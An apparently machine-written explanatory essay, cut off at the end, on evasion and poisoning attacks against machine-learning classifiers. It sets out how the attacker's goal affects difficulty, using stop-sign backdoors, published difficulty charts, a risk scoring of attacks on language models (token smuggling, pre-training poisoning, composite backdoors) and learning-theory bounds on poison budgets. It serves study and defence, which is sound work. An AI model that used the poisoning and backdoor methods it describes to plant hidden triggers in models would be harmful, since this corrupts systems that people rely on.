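# Evasion and poisoning attacks compared: how the attacker's goal affects the difficulty of the attack

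## Evasion, poisoning and the four attacker goals

An attacker can make a machine-learning model give wrong answers in two main ways. An evasion attack changes an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. A poisoning attack changes the training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves. Both are studied in the field of adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first papers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the text of a spam email would get it past a simple filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

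Some attackers only need to lower the model's confidence, while others need one particular wrong answer on one particular input. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) sorted these aims into four goals and ranked them by difficulty. It considered only evasion and excluded tampering with training. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) later applied the same ranking to poisoning as well. Whether the order holds for either attack depends on what each goal requires of the attacker.

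### What a classifier does

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Take the model in a self-driving car that recognises road signs. Its input is a camera image, which to the model is a long list of pixel values. For each class it knows (stop, speed limit, yield and so on) it computes a raw score, and a function called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities:

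$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose there are three classes, and a photograph of a stop sign scores 5 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". The probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Because the probabilities always add up to one, such a model has to give an answer even for a blank picture.

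The scores depend on the model's parameters, which can number in the billions in a large network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap between the model's answers and the correct labels on a set of examples. The developers then check the model on separate test data and put it to use. The survey *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes training from this later stage, in which the parameters stay fixed and the model only computes answers for new inputs. The distinction is less clear in systems that keep learning. If a spam filter retrains on the mail it receives, an attacker can poison it by sending email.

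Training and using a model both rest on the assumption that the training data and the data the model receives in use come from the same distribution. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) calls this assumption stationarity. Evasion breaks it by altering the data the model receives in use, and poisoning breaks it by altering the training data.

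### Two attacks on one stop sign

For the evasion attack, someone puts black and white stickers on a stop sign. The car drives up, the camera takes its picture, and the model answers "speed limit". Nobody has touched the model, and it still reads the next stop sign down the road correctly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a real experiment of this type, in which researchers used such stickers to fool a road-sign classifier. In the notation of the 2015 paper by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces the desired output $Y^*$:

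$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(X+\delta) = Y^*$$

$F$ is the finished model, $X$ is the original image, and $\|\delta\|$ is the distortion, the size of the change under a stated distance measure.

In the poisoning attack, the attacker acts before the model is trained, adding photographs of stop signs to the training set. Each photograph shows a small yellow square on the sign and is labelled "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so the developers' tests find nothing wrong. But when the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign, the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case the square. Biggio and Roli reproduce an example of a backdoored stop sign that a network misclassifies as a speed-limit sign.

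Both examples use a sticker. In evasion, the attacker has to find a pattern that exploits the model as it is, while in the backdoor attack almost any pattern will work, because the model has learned from the training data how to respond to it.

Poisoning does not need a trigger. The attacker could mislabel so many photographs that the model gets worse at road signs in general, which is indiscriminate or availability poisoning. Or they could aim at one sign at one junction and leave all other answers alone, which is instance-targeted poisoning. Biggio and Roli write the attacker's task as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

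$$\max_{D_p} L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w)$$

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $w^*$ that best fit the clean data $D_{tr}$ together with the poison $D_p$. The outer problem chooses the poison so that the resulting model has the largest possible error $L$ on clean validation data $D_{val}$. Computing good poison is much more laborious than computing a good evasion because the attacker has to train a model on a poisoned example to see its effect, or find a mathematical shortcut that replaces training.

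### The four goals

The mildest goal in the 2015 list is confidence reduction, which means lowering the probability the model gives its original answer without necessarily changing the answer. If the attacker brings the "stop" score in the example above down from 5 to 3, the model's confidence falls from 93.6% to about 67%, but the answer is still "stop". This can be enough to do harm. The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues describes an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only above a confidence threshold. A car that brakes only when it is 80% sure of a stop sign would have the same weakness.

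In misclassification, also called untargeted misclassification, the attacker wants the model to give any answer other than the original one. The model may label the stop sign "yield" or "speed limit", and the attacker does not care which.

In targeted misclassification, the attacker chooses a class and produces an input that the model assigns to it. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a set of speckles that a handwritten-digit model classifies as a digit. They also cite work on "fooling images", such as a noise-filled picture that a network classifies with high confidence as a television. The equivalent on the road would be a board covered in static that the car classifies as a stop sign.

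In source/target misclassification, the attacker has to make the model assign a specific input to a specific class. In the digit example, the attacker adds a few speckles to an existing image of one digit so that the model classifies it as another specific digit. With road signs, the attacker has to make the model classify a particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

On this wording, the last two goals differ in where the attacker may start. Targeted misclassification can start from any input, including noise, and a fooling image has no original class. Source/target misclassification must start from a given input. The distinction is easy to miss, partly because later surveys word the goals differently and partly because much of the evasion literature, including Vassilev and colleagues, calls an attack "targeted" whenever the attacker selects the wrong class. That includes attacks on a given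 photograph, which the 2015 scheme calls source/target misclassification.

A model can classify an image of static as a stop sign. The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues plays down the security consequences of such errors because a human would not place the image in any of the classes. That is reasonable if a human is going to check the image, but less reassuring for a self-driving car, which brakes before anyone has looked. The same survey warns that images which force a self-driving car to stop could block a highway.

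### What the attacker needs

An evasion attacker relies on knowledge of the model, queries to it and control of the input. The 2015 paper ranks attackers' knowledge in five levels. The most knowledgeable attacker has the training data and the complete network, and the second has only the network's structure and weights. The third has only similar data and must train a substitute model, hoping that an attack on the substitute will also work on the original (researchers call this transfer). The fourth can submit inputs and see the outputs, and the fifth can only collect pairs of inputs and outputs without choosing them. Most authors reduce these levels to white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the model, and black-box attacks, made with only its outputs or none of its internals. Biggio and Roli object that a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. For example, anyone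 attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on.

Some services answer queries with a probability for every class, while others return only the final label. Probabilities are more useful to the attacker because they show whether a change is helping even before the label changes.

Evasion attackers vary a good deal in how much control they have over the input. Chakraborty and colleagues trace the route from camera image to pixel values to "probability of stop sign" to the brakes. An attacker who can write pixel values directly into that pipeline has far more control than one who can only use stickers, which must work from different distances and angles and in different light. Other applications have different constraints. For example, a malicious program altered to get past a detector must still run and do its damage.

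Chakraborty and colleagues list three capabilities a poisoning attacker may have. In data injection, the attacker can add new examples to the training set but cannot see or change the existing ones. In data modification, the attacker has full access to the training data and can alter it before training. In logic corruption, the attacker can interfere with the learning algorithm and so more or less controls the model.

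Vassilev and colleagues add an important restriction, whether the attacker controls the labels. If the carmaker pays its own staff to label photographs, an outsider can contribute a photograph but can't label it "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning works within that restriction because every poisoned example carries a label that a human would accept. They also point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the poison and later put the trigger in front of the camera.

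Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a poisoner needs to know. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues held that attacks on training, unlike some evasion attacks, require at least some knowledge of the learning model. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box poisoning that only flips labels, though they note that it may require a large percentage of poisoned samples. The two positions are compatible if an attacker can make up for knowing less about the model by poisoning more of the data.

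### The other vocabulary

The poisoning literature mostly does not use the four goals. Its terms come from a taxonomy that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues set out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed further in *The security of machine learning* (2010). These papers grew out of spam filtering and intrusion detection, which have two classes, good and bad. In that setting, an integrity attack increases false negatives (spam gets through) and an availability attack increases false positives (the filter blocks real mail), according to a text hosted by eCampusOntario.

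A road-sign model has no obvious false negatives, so later authors broadened the terms "integrity" and "availability". Biggio and Roli define an integrity violation as one that causes errors without disturbing normal operation, and an availability violation as one that disrupts the system for its legitimate users. They also add two axes, attack specificity and error specificity. Attack specificity ranges from targeted, where the attacker wants errors on a specific set of inputs, to indiscriminate, where any inputs will do. Error specificity is specific if the attacker wants a chosen class and generic if any wrong class will do. "Targeted" here refers to the inputs, not the output class, and Biggio and Roli warn readers about the conflicting usage in a footnote.

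Making either attack error-specific changes the optimisation problems above only slightly. An evasion attacker who wants a chosen class maximises that class's score instead of the score of whichever wrong class is nearest. A poisoner relabels the validation data with the answers they want and minimises the error on those labels. The formulas do not show how much harder the changed problems are to solve.

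Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into four classes:

- Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs.
- Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a small number of chosen inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify inputs that contain the trigger.
- Model poisoning alters the model directly, for instance when many participants train a shared model and one of them submits a malicious update.

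The table sets these terms against the four goals.

| Goal | Violation | Attack specificity | Error specificity | Class of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | Authors differ | Either | No match | No match |
| Misclassification | Either | Either | Generic | Availability, or targeted with no class chosen |
| Targeted misclassification | Integrity | No match | Specific | No exact match; backdoor is closest |
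| Source/target misclassification | Integrity | Targeted | Specific | Targeted with a chosen class, or backdoor |
| No match | Either | Either | Either | Model poisoning |

Confidence reduction fits worst, because error specificity presupposes an error, and a model that recognises a stop sign with 67% confidence has not made one. Papers also differ on which violation it is. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) files reduced confidence on normal inputs under availability, while the 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues discusses it under both availability and integrity. Targeted misclassification is hard to place because the attacker can invent the input, as with a fooling image, and attack specificity has no setting for that. A backdoor is similar in that the attacker can add the trigger to any input and get the chosen class, but a fooling image needs no trigger. Model poisoning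 is left over because it is a means of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues note can serve both availability and integrity attacks.

The mismatch between evasion and poisoning is largest in the row for misclassification. In evasion, the goal is one wrong answer on one image. In poisoning, it is usually a model that is wrong much more often on images in general, which is a far more demanding goal, although both are called "any error". The four goals describe only what happens to the output and leave out how many inputs the attacker wants to affect, which is a major part of the poisoner's choice.

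### What counts as difficult

Researchers measure difficulty in several units, and few of them apply to both attacks.

The usual measure of difficulty for evasion is distortion, or how much the attacker changes the input. For an image, it can be the number of pixels changed ($L_0$), the overall size of the change as a straight-line distance ($L_2$), or the largest change to any single pixel ($L_\infty$). A change can be small by one measure and large by another. Turning ten pixels from black to white in a 28 by 28 image changes only 1.3% of the pixels, but it is the largest possible change by $L_\infty$. When the attacker cannot see inside the model, the number of queries also matters, because a service can charge for queries, limit them or detect them.

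The corresponding measure for poisoning is the poison budget, the number or share of training examples the attacker controls. Whether a paper reports the number or the share matters, because 500 bad examples are 1% of a training set of 50,000 but 0.01% of a set of five million. For backdoors, the size and visibility of the trigger also affect the difficulty of the attack.

Knowledge and access apply to both attacks, but they can only be ranked, not measured. An attacker is better off having the weights than only the labels, and better off being able to edit a dataset than only add to it, but it is unclear by how much. In principle, all of these could be compared by their cost in money, and Vassilev and colleagues mention that an attacker with limited funds could control part of the public datasets that developers train on. However, prices are much rarer in the literature than pixel counts,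 and there is no accepted way to compare a number of altered pixels with a number of poisoned photographs.

None of these measures means much without an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. An experimenter can fix the goal and look for the smallest distortion that achieves it, or fix the distortion and count how often the attack succeeds. Biggio and Roli prefer the second method for judging security, repeated at increasing strengths to plot accuracy against distortion or amount of poison. They argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works, and will use as much distortion as is allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible.

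## Published charts of attack difficulty and the logic behind their order

The ranking of the four goals comes from a chart in a 2015 paper by Papernot and colleagues. The horizontal axis runs from confidence reduction on the left to source/target misclassification on the right. The vertical axis shows five levels of attacker knowledge, with the best-informed attackers at the top. Attacks get harder towards the right, where the goals are more demanding, and towards the bottom, where the attacker knows less. The easiest attack is in the top left corner, where an attacker who has the training data and the complete network only wants to make the model less sure of a stop sign. The hardest is in the bottom right corner, where an attacker who has only a collection of old inputs and outputs wants the model to classify a particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

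Four goals and five levels of knowledge make twenty combinations, and the paper's experiments cover only one, marked by a star in the upper right of the chart. In that combination, an attacker who has the network's structure and weights attempts source/target misclassification, and the attack succeeded in 97% of attempts. The paper's measure of "hardness" compares pairs of classes by how hard it is to turn one given digit into another. It does not compare source/target misclassification with the three goals to its left, so the horizontal order is a judgement that was not tested in the experiments.

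Papernot and colleagues call the vertical order loose, and some of its steps are firmer than others. An attacker with the structure and weights can run a private copy of the network, and so can do anything an attacker limited to queries can. An attacker who can submit queries can also collect pairs of inputs and outputs. But the attacker with only similar training data sits above the one who can query the real model, though neither has everything the other has. Which of the two is better off depends on how well attacks transfer from a substitute model and how many queries the owner allows.

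Chakraborty and colleagues redrew the chart in 2018 as two panels, one for evasion and one for poisoning. In both, the horizontal axis shows the complexity of the goal in increasing order, the vertical axis "loosely represents" the strength of the adversary in decreasing order, and a diagonal shows the complexity of a successful attack. In the evasion panel, strength is mostly knowledge, so an insider who has the model's architecture is stronger than someone who has only images from the car's camera. In the poisoning panel, strength is mostly access to the training data and the learning algorithm.

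The goals, by contrast, are the same in both panels. Chakraborty and colleagues define them by what happens when an adversary provides an input to a classification system, so the definitions describe evasion. They do not redefine the goals for an attacker who provides training data and may never alter an input.

No measurement supports either panel. The survey does describe poisoning experiments, including one in which randomly flipping 40% of the training labels was enough to degrade support vector machines, an older type of classifier. But that result concerns general accuracy, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not compare it with the difficulty of causing a specific error chosen by the attacker. They also say that attacks on training are uncommon because they need a more powerful adversary than evasion does, but the panels have no common scale on which a reader could check this.

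### How later work reused the ranking

The survey also appeared in a journal, as *A survey on adversarial attacks and defences* (2021), and by then the ranking had spread to other fields.

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) redrew the 2015 chart for radio in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*. In their setting, an eavesdropper uses a classifier to recognise a signal's modulation, the scheme by which the signal carries its bits, and the attacker is the transmitter trying to prevent this. They call confidence reduction the easiest goal and targeted misclassification "typically the most difficult". The difficulty of targeted misclassification depends heavily on the signal's true modulation and the one the attacker wants the eavesdropper to see, though, because engineers designed modulations in a hierarchy. They leave out attacks that start from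 noise, because a transmitter's main purpose is to send information.

The version by Flowers and colleagues also sorts attacks by where the attacker launches them. The attacker may have direct access to the classifier's input, may add the change at the transmitter, or may send it from a separate device. A separate device is harder to use because the attacker can't synchronise its signal with the transmission. At the transmitter, a change that fools the eavesdropper is of little use if it also garbles the message for the intended receiver. An untargeted attack from a separate device could well be harder than a targeted one with direct access, but a chart with four goals along one axis cannot show this. Flowers and colleagues tested only untargeted misclassification, so their experiments provide no evidence about the order of the goals.

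Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021) drew a similar chart with three goals in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*. They write that difficulty rises from confidence reduction to targeted misclassification, and that white-box attacks by capable attackers are the easiest. They cite near-perfect results for white-box attacks, which is some support for the knowledge axis, but they give no support for the order of the goals. Their example of a targeted attack is a file from malware family A that the attacker wants the model to assign to family B. In the 2015 scheme this is source/target misclassification, so their chart combines that scheme's two rightmost goals.

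Other papers repeat the list of goals without ranking them by difficulty. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, give three goals and remark that the literature on altered inputs had not explored confidence reduction. If so, the supposedly easiest goal also had the least evidence. Ogonna, Adeniran and Adeyemo (2024), in *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks*, list all four goals, which they take from a 2019 review, and study whether a model's uncertainty can reveal the attacker's goal.

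The chart's popularity is weak evidence that its order is correct. Those who repeated the order relied on the original judgement or on general plausibility, and none of them compared the goals by experiment.

### An expert scoring of attacks on language models

In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) rated fifty attacks on the large language models that schools and universities use. They used DREAD, a risk framework named after its five criteria: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 10, and the average is the attack's risk score.

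Exploitability is the closest measure to difficulty, but a higher score means an easier attack. A 10 means that the attacker needs only available tools or public information and no special skill, and a 5 means that the attack requires specialised methods.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Exploitability | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Rewords or respells the input | 10 | 8.5 |
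| Token smuggling | Splits up banned words so that a filter misses them | 10 | 9 |
| Adversarial image | Makes small changes to an image's pixels | 5 | 6.5 |
| Dataset poisoning | Adds bad content to a specialised dataset | 10 | 8 |
| Pre-training poisoning | Plants content in public internet sources | 10 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning poisoning | Adds harmful data to the last stage of training | 7.5 | 8 |
| Composite backdoor | Scatters a trigger over several parts of the prompt | 5 | 5.5 |

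Zahid and colleagues classify only obfuscation and token smuggling as evasion, though an adversarial image is also an altered input to a finished model. Under this classification, evasion looks like the greater risk: its two attacks score 8.5 and 9, while the three poisoning attacks score 8, 7 and 8. Difficulty explains little of that gap. Obfuscation and dataset poisoning have identical scores on four criteria, and obfuscation scores half a point higher overall only because Zahid and colleagues expect it to affect more users. Two of the three poisoning attacks have the same exploitability score as the evasion attacks. Scores within each type range from 5 to 10, a much wider spread than any difference between the types.

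Zahid and colleagues describe their scores as subjective and expect other experts to score differently. Their separate ratings of attack complexity are also sometimes inconsistent. They rate dataset poisoning as medium in the prose and low in the table. They give a backdoor planted during fine-tuning the top score for exploitability, although they rate the same attack high in their complexity table for the skill and knowledge it needs.

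None of this tests the 2015 order, because the assessment scores attack methods, not goals. An obfuscated prompt would get a 10 whether it was meant to cause any error at all or one particular answer.

### Some input, a given input or every input

Testing the order requires knowing what each goal means, and the meaning of targeted misclassification has shifted. For Papernot and colleagues, a single noise image classified as the chosen class is enough. Chakraborty and colleagues keep nearly the same definition but add an example in which "any input image" is classified as a "go" sign.

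The word "any" could mean whichever image the attacker chooses, which would make the example agree with the definition, but it more naturally means every image. Ogonna and colleagues express this second meaning more clearly. In their version of targeted misclassification, the model outputs "cat" for every adversarial sample it receives, while in source/target misclassification it labels only dogs as cats.

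Written with quantifiers, the difference is plain. Let $t$ be the class the attacker wants and $\varepsilon$ the largest distortion they can use. The 2015 version of targeted misclassification requires that some input gives the class:

$$\exists X:\; F(X) = t$$

Source/target misclassification requires it of a given input $X_0$, after a small enough change:

$$\exists \delta,\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon:\; F(X_0+\delta) = t$$

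The example with the "go" sign requires it of every input:

$$\forall X\ \exists \delta,\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon:\; F(X+\delta) = t$$

An attacker who can make a model classify every image as "go" can also make it classify a particular stop sign as "go", and an attacker who can do that has found at least one image that works. In order of increasing difficulty, the goals are therefore "some input", "a given input" and "every input", though some may be equally difficult. The 2015 chart fits this order if targeted misclassification means "some input", because it places targeted misclassification to the left of source/target misclassification. If targeted misclassification means "every input", as the later example suggests, the two should change places.

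In a still harder version, a single change $\delta$ has to work on all inputs, like one sticker that turns every road sign into "go". It is unclear from the example's wording whether the attacker may tailor the change to each image.

The limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change also matters. Chakraborty and colleagues call it trivial to craft an adversarial input with a large change, and with no limit an attacker could replace the picture of the stop sign with a picture of a "go" sign. The "some input" version has the same weakness, because a photograph of a real "go" sign satisfies it. To describe an attack, that version must also require that a person would not put the image in that class. This rules out the photograph of the real sign but still allows a noise image.

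### Testing the order for evasion

Part of the order needs no experiment. Suppose an attacker makes the model classify a certain stop sign as a speed-limit sign. They have then also made it give an answer other than "stop". Every success at source/target misclassification is a success at misclassification too, so the cheapest way to cause any error cannot cost more than the cheapest way to cause a chosen one. Let $c(X_0,t)$ be the smallest distortion that makes $X_0$ come out as class $t$. The smallest distortion that causes any error is then

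$$c_{\text{any}}(X_0) = \min_{s \ne F(X_0)} c(X_0,s) \;\le\; c(X_0,t)$$

for every wrong class $t$. The same reasoning applies to queries, computing time or money, as long as both goals start from the same input and face the same restrictions. HEART library's *Attack Types*, a documentation page for software that tests models against attacks, gives an informal version of it: a targeted attack has to push the input into one specific class, whereas an untargeted one can use any neighbouring class. The page says "often harder", which is about right, because the inequality allows for ties.

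A small model shows the sizes involved. Its input is a pair of numbers, $x$ and $y$, and it has three classes with the scores

$$A = 0, \qquad B = 2x-1, \qquad C = 2y-3$$

The attacker starts from the origin, where the model answers A with a probability of about 0.71. Distance is the ordinary straight-line distance.

| Move from the origin | Scores of A, B and C | Probability of A | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
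| None | 0, −1, −3 | 0.71 | The answer is A |
| 0.25 along $x$ | 0, −0.5, −3 | 0.60 | The answer is still A, with less confidence |
| 0.5 along $x$ | 0, 0, −3 | 0.49 | A and B tie |
| 1.5 along $y$ | 0, −1, 0 | 0.42 | A and C tie |

The classifier's answer changes once the input moves just past a tie. Reducing confidence can therefore take a change of 0.25 or less, while causing any error takes slightly more than 0.5 and causing an error that has to be C takes slightly more than 1.5. The charts rank the three goals in the same order. But an attacker who wants B needs no larger change than one who will accept any error, because B is the nearest wrong class. Much of the difficulty of causing a chosen error depends on which class the attacker chooses, as Flowers and colleagues found reason to expect for radio signals.

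Whether choosing C requires extra distortion also depends on the unit. If distortion is the number of input values changed, each of the two errors takes one change, so choosing C requires no extra distortion. In a model with only two classes, this is true in every unit because each input has only one possible wrong answer. For a malicious file given to a malware detector that answers "malicious" or "benign", misclassification and source/target misclassification are therefore the same goal.

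An attacker who has to turn every input into C needs a larger distortion limit. The model assigns a second input, at $x=2$, $y=0$, to B. The nearest point where C ties with the top class is about 2.12 away, so turning both this input and the origin into C requires a limit of about 2.12, compared with 1.5 for the origin alone. An attacker who may start anywhere can submit $x=0$, $y=2$, which the model already classifies as C, and there is no original input from which to measure a distortion.

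This last case is the 2015 version of targeted misclassification, and it does not fit in the sequence. A fooling image has no original answer to change, so it is not a misclassification in the chart's sense. Source/target misclassification is at least as hard as either of the two middle goals, but those two have no logical order.

The argument also concerns the smallest change that would succeed, which a real attacker still has to find. An untargeted attacker could search for the smallest change towards each wrong class and keep the best result. With 1,000 classes, that takes 999 searches, where a targeted attacker runs one. The untargeted attacker can always stop after one search and accept whatever distortion it gives, but the attack with the least distortion may not be the one that needs the least computing.

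### Where confidence reduction breaks the pattern

Misclassification usually includes confidence reduction, since a model that no longer answers "stop" usually assigns "stop" a lower probability than before. If the original class starts with a probability above one half, a change of answer always involves a drop, because no other class can catch up until that probability has fallen to one half or below.

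When the model's original confidence is below one half, misclassification does not guarantee confidence reduction. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and an attack changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The answer switches from the first class to the second, but the first class also gains probability because the third loses enough for both to rise. Confidence reduction is not necessarily the harder goal for that input, since a slight change in some other direction may well lower the first class's probability.

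"Confidence" can also mean the probability of whatever answer the model now gives, and the exceptions are common under that meaning. Ogonna and colleagues reproduce an image that a model classifies as a dog with 71.2% confidence before an attack and as a cat with 83.4% confidence afterward. The model's confidence in its answer rose by 12 points, even though its probability for "dog" fell to 16.6% at most. Confidence reduction as the attacker's goal refers to the probability for "dog".

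The charts also leave out how far the attacker needs to lower the model's confidence. In the model with scores A, B and C, a move of 0.25 brings A down to 0.60, which might be enough to keep a car from braking. Getting A below 0.45 would take a move of about 0.58, more than the 0.5 at which the answer changes. A large confidence reduction can therefore require a bigger move than a misclassification, so only modest reductions belong at the far left of the charts.

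### Testing the order for poisoning

For a single test input, the reasoning about evasion also applies to poisoning. If a model trained on poisoned data classifies a particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign, it has also failed to classify it as a stop sign, so the smallest poison budget for causing any error on that sign cannot exceed the smallest budget for causing the chosen error. Training usually involves some randomness, but every run that produces the chosen error also counts as a success for an attacker who wants any error, so with the same poison that attacker's success rate is at least as high.

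For poisoners, however, "any error" usually means an error rate above some level $\tau$ over inputs in general:

$$\Pr\left[F_P(X) \ne Y\right] \ge \tau$$

Here $Y$ is the correct label of $X$. This is indiscriminate poisoning, and neither it nor the chosen error on one sign includes the other. If the clean model makes 500 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, an attacker who flips one chosen stop sign raises the error rate only from 5% to 5.01%. Another attacker may raise it to 30% and still leave that stop sign among the 7,000 images the model gets right, or make it come out as "yield" when the first attacker wanted "speed limit". Since either attack can succeed while the other fails, inclusion can't establish which is harder, and only experiments can show which needs more poison.

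Some cases fall in between. Suppose an attacker wants all stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs, and stop signs make up a tenth of the test images. If the clean model classified all of them correctly, success adds 10 percentage points to the error rate. That would also satisfy an indiscriminate attacker who wanted a rise of 10 points, but not one who wanted 25. How the two goals compare depends on how many inputs each covers, which neither panel of the 2018 chart shows.

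If targeted misclassification means getting the chosen answer on every input, a poisoned model that answers "go" to every sign achieves it. That model also achieves source/target misclassification for the class "go", and with ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time, which is a severe case of indiscriminate poisoning. Read this way, targeted misclassification is the most demanding goal on the poisoning panel, although it is third in the panel's order. For an attacker who can change the learning algorithm, however, it is about the easiest goal, because a program that always returns "go" takes one line. With that much access, the four goals hardly differ in difficulty.

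Stealth complicates the order further. Ogonna and colleagues describe source/target misclassification as making *only* dogs come out as cats. An evasion attack meets the "only" condition automatically, since it leaves the model and its other answers unchanged. This is harder for a poisoner, because each poisoned example can affect the answers to other inputs. If the goal includes leaving other answers unchanged, a model that calls everything a cat fails, so achieving the "every input" goal no longer achieves the "given input" one.

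Backdoors follow a simple order again if we compare only inputs that contain the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model classify every stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign also causes an error on every one of those signs, so causing a chosen error cannot be easier than causing an unspecified one. It may be no harder either, because a poisoner who controls the labels has to put a wrong label on each poisoned photograph anyway, and "speed limit" takes no more effort to write than "yield".

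## What theorems say about the smallest successful attack

Learning theory can help determine whether it takes more poison to change the answer on one stop sign or to raise the error on road signs in general, which definitions alone cannot settle. Some theorems show that a successful attack of a certain size always exists, which gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful attack. Others give a lower bound by showing that a good defence withstands every attack below a certain size.

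### Concentration of measure

Most of the ceilings rest on a fact about high-dimensional probability called concentration of measure. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the number of heads falls within 1,500 of 500,000 99.7% of the time. About half of all possible sequences have a majority of heads, and turning over about 1,500 coins, or 0.15% of them, is almost always enough to give one of the other sequences a majority too.

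The same is true of sets far less tidy than "a majority of heads". Take any set $S$ of sequences of $n$ independent values, and measure distance by the number of values changed. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand on the share of sequences within $b$ changes of $S$:

$$\Pr[\text{within } b \text{ changes of } S] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\Pr[S]}$$

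If $n$ is a million and $S$ has a probability of 1%, 3,035 changes are enough to reach $S$ from 99% of all sequences. For fixed probabilities, the number of changes grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so its share of $n$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

### Moving an input into the error region

To apply this to evasion, let $S$ be the set of inputs that a trained model gets wrong. If the model errs on 1% of clean inputs, $S$ has probability 1%, and concentration implies that almost every other input is close to one in $S$. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that on suitable input spaces of dimension $n$, an attacker can turn nearly any input into a misclassified one with a change of order $\sqrt{n}$. These spaces include the surface of a sphere, Gaussian noise, the unit cube and any input made of independent components. This result assumes that typical distances across the space are of order $n$; if distances are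 rescaled to be of order 1, the change is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of all inputs were more than $b$ away from any mistake. That half is a large set, so by concentration all but a tiny share of inputs lie within $b$ of it. The model's mistakes make up more than that tiny share, so at least one mistake lies within $b$ of the half, which contradicts the assumption. A change of size $b$ therefore reaches a mistake from more than half of all inputs, and applying concentration again extends this to almost all of them.

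The following figures assume that pixels are independent, which they aren't in real images. For a model with 1% error and an attacker who wants to succeed on 99% of inputs, the bound is 85 changed pixels in a 28 by 28 image, or 11%, and 680 in a 224 by 224 image, or 1.4%. As images get larger, the bound rises in number of pixels but falls as a share of the image.

The theorem also covers errors chosen by the attacker, because Mahloujifar and colleagues allow $S$ to be any undesired event. Suppose the model wrongly answers "speed limit" on only 0.01% of inputs. This set is a hundred times smaller, but the bound for the 28 by 28 image rises only from 85 pixels to 104 (22%), because it depends on the logarithm of the probability of $S$. Both figures are upper limits, and the smallest changes that work may be far below them and much further apart. The altered image may also no longer show a stop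 sign, since an error in the theorem is any answer that differs from the true class of the altered image.

### Poisoning one chosen input

A training set of $m$ examples is also a long sequence, in which each value is a whole labelled photograph. Now let $S$ be the collection of training sets from which the learner produces a model that gets one particular stop sign wrong. Most clean training sets are close to a member of $S$, and the attacker only has to replace the examples in which the two differ. If clean training leads to an error on that sign with probability $\varepsilon$, and the attacker wants to raise this to $1-\gamma$, then Mahloujifar and colleagues show that a sufficient number of replacements is

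$$b = \sqrt{m \,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}}$$

All of the replacements carry correct labels, so this is clean-label poisoning.

With a million training examples, and ignoring the logarithm, an attacker needs to replace about 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, to make failure on the chosen sign almost certain. With the logarithm included, raising the chance of failure from 1% to 99% takes 3,035 replacements. Even if clean training would produce the error only once in a trillion runs, the attacker needs only about 5,700. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, $\varepsilon$ is the probability that clean training produces that answer. When that probability is 0.01%, the attacker needs about 3,720 replacements, 22% more than for causing any error that starts at a probability of 1%.

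The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the sign and the complete training set, and that the learner is deterministic. It also shows only that an attacker can make an error more frequent if it already happens occasionally. If no clean training set leads to an error on the sign, $S$ contains none of the sets that clean sampling can produce, and the formula does not guarantee the attacker any success.

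### Raising the error over all inputs

The theory of indiscriminate poisoning is older. In the malicious-noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example has a probability $\eta$ of coming from an adversary, who can supply any input with any label. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ only if

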